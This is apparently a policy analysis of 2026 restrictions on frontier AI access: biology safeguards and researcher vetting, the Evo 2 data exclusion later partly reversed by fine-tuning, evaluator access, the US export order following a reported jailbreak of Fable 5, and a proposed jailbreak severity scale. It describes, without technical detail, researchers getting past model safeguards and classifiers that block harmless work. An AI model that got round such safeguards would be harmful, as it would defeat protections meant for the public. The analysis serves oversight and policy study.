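On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules its classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Patients could ask about test results, students could study biology, and doctors got more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the company acknowledged that professional researchers and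 drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

The 85% figure is therefore a poor measure of the most valuable lost uses. A thousand students who can now ask about cell division count for more in it than one team whose vaccine project remains blocked. Anthropic explained why such projects are difficult to allow. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. As in cybersecurity, the request alone may not reveal its purpose.

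The alternative is to vet individual scientists. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme within weeks. In August, it offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but still limited biologists and chemists to Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. By then it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists it was building with the US government. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it still expected to open enrolment "soon", according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

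By late November, scientists could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest model as available to vetted organisations. By then, most professional biologists had waited about five months for abilities that programmers could buy in June. They had Opus in the meantime, so their loss was the difference between the two models, and nobody has published an estimate of its value.

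OpenAI has a similar arrangement with two levels. According to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use its main models for legitimate biological work after describing themselves and their plans. They have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology.

Vetting may work better in biology than in cybersecurity, because a biologist usually needs a laboratory, and many institutions already review dangerous experiments before they begin. A developer can ask for proof that the institution approved the work. This check would be less useful against a government that runs a secret weapons programme inside an ordinary research institute. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

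Passing requests to a weaker model also becomes less effective as the weaker models improve. On Anthropic's protein design test, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper general model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A developer that relies on switching therefore has to keep adding safeguards to the fallback model, which may then refuse biologists as well.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

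The makers of Evo 2 chose to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Evo 2 learned from the DNA of living things much as Claude learned from text, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it with university partners and the chip company Nvidia in February 2025. They published the weights, code and training data, so they could not refuse anyone access later.

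In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi and colleagues (2025) explained that they had removed from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. As intended, the published model was poor at modelling these viruses, and its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses were close to guesswork. It remained capable in other areas, including with viruses that infect only bacteria, which doctors hope to use against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

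This kind of limit needs no identity checks and produces no false alarms. But it applies equally to vaccine researchers and terrorists, and no verification programme can restore the researchers' access.

Other scientists later undid part of the exclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, reported that their altered version of Evo 2 had become better at modelling human viruses, including some it had not been trained on. They also tested whether it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. It scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a small improvement that falls far short of the ability to design a working virus. Still, the result shows that leaving data out of an open-weight model delays capable people rather than stopping them. Leaving data out may be more effective against people who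 lack the skill to alter the model, although few of them could have used its predictions anyway.

### A laboratory trial of novices

Most evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons comes from written tests and expert opinion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a more realistic test, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted tasks chosen to resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and half could use only the internet.

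In groups of about 76, four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

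The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist. The marginal risk of giving these people the models appears to have been small, so refusing them would probably have prevented little harm. But so few people finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a meaningful effect. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the true difference in success rate between 9 percentage points worse with AI and 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would nearly double the success rate.

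The trial provides much less evidence about refusing unvetted users of 2026 models. Mythos 5 is much more capable than anything the participants used, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models of its generation. Anthropic's own exercises used later models but mostly tested people with doctorates, in small groups and on paper.

Unvetted users also include trained biologists, and Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that the people who gain most from the publication of new knowledge are capable enough to use it but could not manage alone. A trial of novices leaves out this middle group, so it cannot show that Anthropic was wrong to restrict Fable 5, whose new biology safeguards were largely a response to well-funded groups with some expertise.

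A better trial would give 2026 models to people with a year or two of laboratory training, with enough participants to detect a doubling in success. It could also measure the effect of the refusal by comparing participants who use Fable 5 with safeguards, Mythos 5 without them, or the best open-weight model.

### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic ran most of the tests behind these decisions itself. Outsiders who want to check them face the same refusals as other users, unless the company makes an exception. It did give some outside groups early versions of the model, including some without the training that makes Claude avoid harm.

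Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators usually get too little access, information and time. AISI and the research group Apollo each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can only send questions and read answers may miss a dangerous ability because they did not think of the right question or because a safeguard blocked the answer. They may also overstate a danger if they have no time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

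Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they link to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
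| AL3 | Full view, with freedom to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

An evaluator with deeper access could use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack, leak the weak points of its safeguards, or pass trade secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a visitor does, and secure rooms for reading documents. Developers can also let evaluators test a model's internal workings without giving them its weights. These measures take staff time, which is a burden just before a release but a modest one for a company of Anthropic's size.

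Fable 5 shows why testing time matters. Anthropic's bug bounty programme for outside hackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first look. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* recounts that, within days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The model was then suspended. A longer test before the release might have found the problem while Anthropic could still fix it quietly.

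Official evaluators are also too few to replace ordinary researchers, who find problems that nobody commissioned them to look for. These researchers need to know when a safeguard has changed an answer, and they need access to the same version of a model for long enough that others can repeat their work. Developers could meet both needs without removing any safeguard by marking each changed answer in the model's output and keeping old versions available to researchers for a fixed period.

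## The US order barring foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic had already chosen to refuse customers in China and limit Mythos 5 to vetted partners, but the order required it to exclude users by nationality. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised the government a larger role in testing its models.

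### From Amazon's warning to the reversal

The order followed a warning from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it would not specify.

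The letter came that afternoon from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. He gave no reason, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

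| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 |
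| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, points out that people sign up for an AI service with an email address and a form that does not ask for their nationality. The company can estimate where users are, but they can hide their location with a VPN, and an engineer in San Francisco may be a foreign national.

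On 26 June, within two weeks of the order, the government partially reversed it by dropping the nationality test for a list of organisations it trusted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's exemption, which covered the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. An Indian engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 if she worked for a listed bank but not for an unlisted one.

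### Whether using a model counts as an export

Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in California counts as exporting it to India. The rule treats everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders) as foreign.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. The requirement starts immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

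The regulation Lutnick cited fits the order badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered citizens of every foreign country, and Lutnick did not say what military-intelligence use the models made possible. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

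It is also doubtful that a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. The law is clearest about a model's weights. If Anthropic lets a French employee open the weights file, it has probably released technology to her. But customers never receive that file. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to an ability rather than possession of the technology.

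Harvard Law Review doubts that such access is a "release", which the deemed export rule requires. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The rule also exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories copy models through distillation, as Anthropic often warns. That would be a good argument about a laboratory that sends millions of requests, but it would be weak for ordinary users, such as a nurse in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

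Commerce could instead have argued that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That argument could justify keeping dangerous answers from foreign nationals, but to justify withholding every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

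Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, so it evidently doubted that existing law was enough. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving open whether it had the power to impose them.

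Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents an argument for the order based on urgency: if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and examine the technical details afterwards. This makes sense if access could do irreversible harm within days, but it depends heavily on what the officials had actually seen.

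### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter gave no reason, so the public heard the government's case from individual officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and used export controls only after the company refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release.

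Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models.

Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding. On the day of the order, it said it had seen a demonstration that found a few simple, already known flaws. It gave a fuller account on 30 June, adding that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, its own small, inexpensive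 model.

If those results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. However, the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers had tried, and officials could reasonably worry that someone would use the method, or a refinement of it, to obtain something more dangerous. Anthropic answered that the method had worked only within a margin of mostly harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution. Confirming this would take attempts by skilled attackers, not just a comparison of answers already in the report.

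Anthropic gave Amazon's report to an outside reviewer, Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security. She had earlier advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and of technology with military uses. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had obtained the kind of help that software defenders need every day. Anthropic chose her, so her review was not fully independent, but she has more relevant experience than most. She wrote that she and others were staking their professional reputations on their view of the controls.

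Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos warned that the order had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic did not go that far in its own defence. It denied only that the jailbreak gave anyone those abilities, and it says Mythos 5 is better at both than any other model. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview had also found a clear lead.

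The jailbreak also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Only vetted partners had that model, and Anthropic had given it fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards offered those partners nothing new. The disputed report that a group linked to China had gained access would explain this better, but Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report has a single source.

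Hoefer thinks the two sides may have been applying different standards. Anthropic and the security experts asked whether the model added to what an adversary could already do. A government might instead restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The best argument for doing so is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof of added risk may mean acting too late. Hoefer also expects officials to lean towards this standard because testing one model is easier than tracking every rival. Its drawback is that almost every frontier model has some sensitive ability and so could be restricted.

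The worry about acting too late is strongest for open-weight models. Anthropic hosted Fable 5 and removed it within hours, so the government could have waited a few days for tests and still stopped further use. But it could not have recovered any exploits that attackers obtained in the meantime.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not pass the bar set by Mythos. That claim concerns Mythos's full abilities, so it does not address Anthropic's point about Fable 5 with its safeguards on. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view of the old safeguards correctly, the department had forced the withdrawal of a model that its own testers considered well protected.

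### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor but trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, which affects programmers everywhere. After the reversal restored foreigners' access to the model, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

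Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign engineers to help with the testing. It will report significant jailbreaks promptly, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and supply computing power for government research. DW, citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Anthropic describes some of these promises as a continuation of nearly two years of work with government testers, so not all of them were concessions.

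Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Score | Question | Low | High |
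| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | It works on one flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does an attack take once the attacker knows the method? | Much skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two attempts |
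| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the method? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for example if there is no quick way to block the method, but they may not lower it.

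Capability gain means marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The capability gain in the June dispute was zero on Anthropic's evidence, which makes the finding CJS-0, and large on Sacks's account. The scale would not have settled the dispute by itself, but it would have shown that they disagreed about one measurable thing, and an independent laboratory could then have run the comparison. The scale also needs a rule about which models count as available. If one developer's weak safeguards make an ability easy to get, every other developer's jailbreaks score lower, even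 though the world has become more dangerous.

### Voluntary review and the GPT-5.6 preview

Commerce imposed the controls ten days after Trump chose a voluntary system. His executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* confirms that participation was optional. R Street Institute reports that Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after the industry objected, and that the final order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It argues that the Commerce directive was the kind of compulsory approval the order had rejected, with even less procedure.

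Axios quoted a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government several times of its plans to release Fable 5 and that the government did not object. If so, a developer could notify officials of a release in advance, hear no objection, and still lose the product three days after launch.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through voluntary review after that. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model to partners the government had approved, and the company began with a preview for roughly 20 customers. OpenAI objected but complied without receiving a letter like Lutnick's, having just seen the government take a rival's best product off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order. One person familiar with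 the Anthropic case had already told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

In July, press reports claimed that officials were choosing which customers could use new models, and the White House denied it. The denial could be narrowly accurate if developers proposed the names and officials only approved them. For Mythos 5, however, the government's role is on record, because Lutnick attached a list of exempt organisations to his letter of 26 June. Companies not on the list could not get the model, whoever had suggested the names. The letter raised the question of what criteria the government used, as Anthropic's choice of partners had already done for the company.

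The restriction on GPT-5.6 did not last, and by the end of November 2026 individuals could get even the less restricted GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue. By then, both companies had also released stronger models to the public, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and each did its own vetting for the most sensitive versions. In practice, the companies now screened users by identity and work instead of nationality, while keeping their existing regional bans.

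### Nationality as a sign of danger

Nationality has some advantages as a test because it is on record, unlike intentions, and because a foreign government may be able to pressure its citizens abroad. The deemed export rule also makes sense for an engineer who has studied secret source code and can take that knowledge home, but a customer of a hosted model gets only the model's answers.

Even if foreigners were more dangerous on average, almost everyone excluded by a nationality test would be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 American users and one in 20,000 foreign users would misuse Fable 5. A foreign user would be five times as likely to misuse it, but 19,999 of every 20,000 people excluded would be harmless.

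The order also added little to existing refusals. Anthropic did not serve China or Russia before June, so those who lost access were mainly in friendly countries or living in the United States. They included Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing, who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in hospitals' and power companies' software, and the British government's testers at AISI, who had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A jailbreak had prompted the order, but read literally, it required a licence for some of the people best able to find others.

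Citizens of hostile states who live in supported countries are one newly excluded group that does raise the concern about compulsion Anthropic cites for its own ban on Chinese-controlled companies. A Chinese citizen with an independent British employer could use Fable 5 before the order but not under it. A rule aimed only at that group would have been much narrower than the order, which also excluded Canadians, but it would still have shut out many people who had left China because they disliked its government.

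The nationality test misses dangerous Americans. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal or an American working secretly for a foreign state could have kept access. R Street Institute notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer abroad. State hackers are well equipped to evade such a rule because they already use false identities and borrowed accounts, as GTG-1002's access to Claude suggests. Stopping them would require checking every user's documents, and even then someone using a stolen American identity would pass.

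The order affected laboratories immediately, since many of Anthropic's employees were born abroad and needed the models for their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on the weights alone could bar some of the researchers who had to fix the problem the government was worried about. In the longer term, he expected such a rule to make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit foreign talent, on which the country's lead in AI depends. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, so the order did not apply to them long enough to test that prediction.

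Ordinary employers would have had a harder time. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find out which foreign employees and contractors could access the models, including indirectly through a sales system or programming tool that used Fable 5 in the background. For example, a hospital might have had to check its nurses' immigration status before updating its scheduling software.

US policy exempts fundamental research from the deemed export rule, so a Chinese doctoral student in Boston may read any published paper on AI. Under the June order, her professor would have had to stop her from asking Fable 5 about the same paper. This would have been difficult in research groups, whose members share code, accounts and automated tools. A professor who wanted to avoid the risk of a violation could have stopped using the model or stopped hiring foreign students.

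### Allied dependence on American models

Allied governments learned that the United States could, without warning, remove a product their companies relied on. The next day, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that the episode was being called a "wake-up call". In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (New Statesman, 2026), Key asked whether Britain was ready to lose access to the latest technology. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and took the episode as another reason for Europe to build its own technology.

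European researchers disagreed about how to do that, and The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects their views. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint effort on the scale of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French company Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked large data centres and the electricity to run them.

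Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. A commercial contract would not have helped in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order and cut off customers who had contracts. Europe would have to rely mainly on Röttger's trade threats, or on an agreement between governments that protected allies' access in advance.

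Companies seemed less alarmed than governments. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes Francesca Musiani of the French research organisation CNRS as saying that most European businesses were putting productivity and performance ahead of full independence. The French defence company Thales had signed a cloud partnership with Google the month before. This approach may be sensible, since the best European alternative would be worse every day, while the American supply had been interrupted for less than three weeks. Customers could also fall back on Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover.

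The order would do long-term harm if customers lost trust because they expected more interruptions. The R Street Institute described it as an advertisement for other countries to develop their own AI or find other partners, and some customers have looked to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. The effect of lost trust will be hard to separate from allies' other reasons for wanting their own technology.

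### Accountability, evidence and appeal

Unlike a company, a government can bind every supplier under its laws. When Anthropic refuses a customer, OpenAI may accept them, but a general US rule would bind both companies. This is probably the best reason to have governments make such decisions. The US government wasted this advantage in its June order by naming only one company's models while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Even a general rule would leave Chinese models available.

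State decisions should also be more accountable, since officials answer to elected politicians and the courts. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his technical evidence and the names of those who had produced it. In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen before access returned. Kessler answered questions in a public hearing, but only after the order had ended. He confirmed that BIS had not gone through a review by other departments and said such letters did not require one.

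Researchers had held Anthropic to account more quickly that same week, when their complaints made it drop its hidden limits on AI research within about two days. But customers can influence a company only if it needs their business. A refused user in Hong Kong has very little influence, and no legislature can easily question Anthropic on that user's behalf.

The government has secret intelligence and can test several companies' models against one another. A developer knows its own model and safeguards better than anyone, but it also wants to sell the model. In June, Anthropic published a comparison that supported its commercial interest, while the government sent an order without giving a reason. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that third-party testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Amazon's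 report does not fit well as third-party testing, because Amazon both invests in Anthropic and develops competing AI models.

It was hard not to suspect favouritism, because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply chain risk. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Neither fact shows why Commerce acted, and the quick reversal suggests that the department did not want a lasting punishment. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to dismiss.

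The right of appeal was weak in both kinds of refusal. Anthropic could apply for licences or sue, but it negotiated instead, accepting stricter safeguards and closer government involvement in what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls a "fragile truce". A developer with less money and fewer contacts in Washington might have waited longer or accepted worse terms. Foreign customers had no procedure of their own, because only the supplier could apply for a licence to serve them. Anthropic does let users it has banned appeal through a form, but an appeal cannot help those to whom it has applied its rules correctly.

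CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but doubted that more regulation meant more security. CAISI already tests models before release, so Hoefer sees a practical way forward if the government publishes which results lead to which restrictions. Had it done so earlier, Anthropic could have known before 9 June whether Fable 5 was likely to pass, and customers abroad could have known what had to change before they regained access.

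## Open-weight models as substitutes for refused access

Anyone who loses access to Claude or GPT can download an open-weight model instead. Chinese companies published the strongest open-weight models of 2026, and neither Anthropic nor the US government can take back downloaded copies. These models are weaker than the best closed ones, so the value of a refusal depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up.

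### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

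The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, based partly on unpublished tests, while DeepSeek's own figures put it about two months behind.

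AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag between open and closed models in cyber abilities only. AISI gave two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, then looked for closed models with similar scores and compared release dates. GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. AISI also ran the 32-step simulated attack it had used on Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

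AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't cover other abilities. A model could be close to the frontier at finding software flaws and much further behind at designing proteins. AISI adds that the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Other estimates vary with the model and the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index of general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from December and February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates, for visual reasoning and cyber abilities.

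| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
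| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning | Several | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Chinese companies have released stronger models since most of these tests. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Kimi K3 ranked third on one independent index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily described in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) as the largest open model in the world. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 later that month.

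Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of the lag for these November models. CafeF's Vietnamese article *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* notes that Moonshot itself supplied most of K3.1 Pro's scores. It contrasts them with an independent test of professional work, such as finance and law. The best open model listed in that test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed 5.4% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12%.

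### What a lag buys

If an equally good open-weight substitute arrives after four months, a refusal delays people who can run the substitute by at most four months. After that, giving them the refused model would add almost no risk.

In an invented example, a closed model finds 1,200 serious flaws and defenders repair 400 a month, so they finish in three months. The danger can be measured in flaw-months, each being one flaw that attackers could find and use for one month. If attackers had the model from the first day, an average of 600 flaws would be open over the three months, for a total of 1,800 flaw-months.

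If the developer gives the model only to defenders and attackers get a substitute four months later, defenders will have finished their repairs a month earlier, so the exposure is zero. If the substitute arrives after two months, 400 flaws are still open, and defenders take another month to repair them. That is an average of 200 open flaws for one month, or 200 flaw-months, so the refusal still prevents 89% of the exposure.

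The result is much worse if repairs are slow. The table also includes a case in which defenders repair 100 flaws a month and need a year.

| Time needed for repairs | Exposure prevented with a four-month lag | Exposure prevented with a two-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 100% | 89% |
| 12 months | 56% | 31% |

If defenders work at a steady pace for p months and the substitute arrives after t months, where t ≤ p, the share prevented is 1 − (1 − t/p)². The open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports were slower than the defenders in either case, since they had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws by November.

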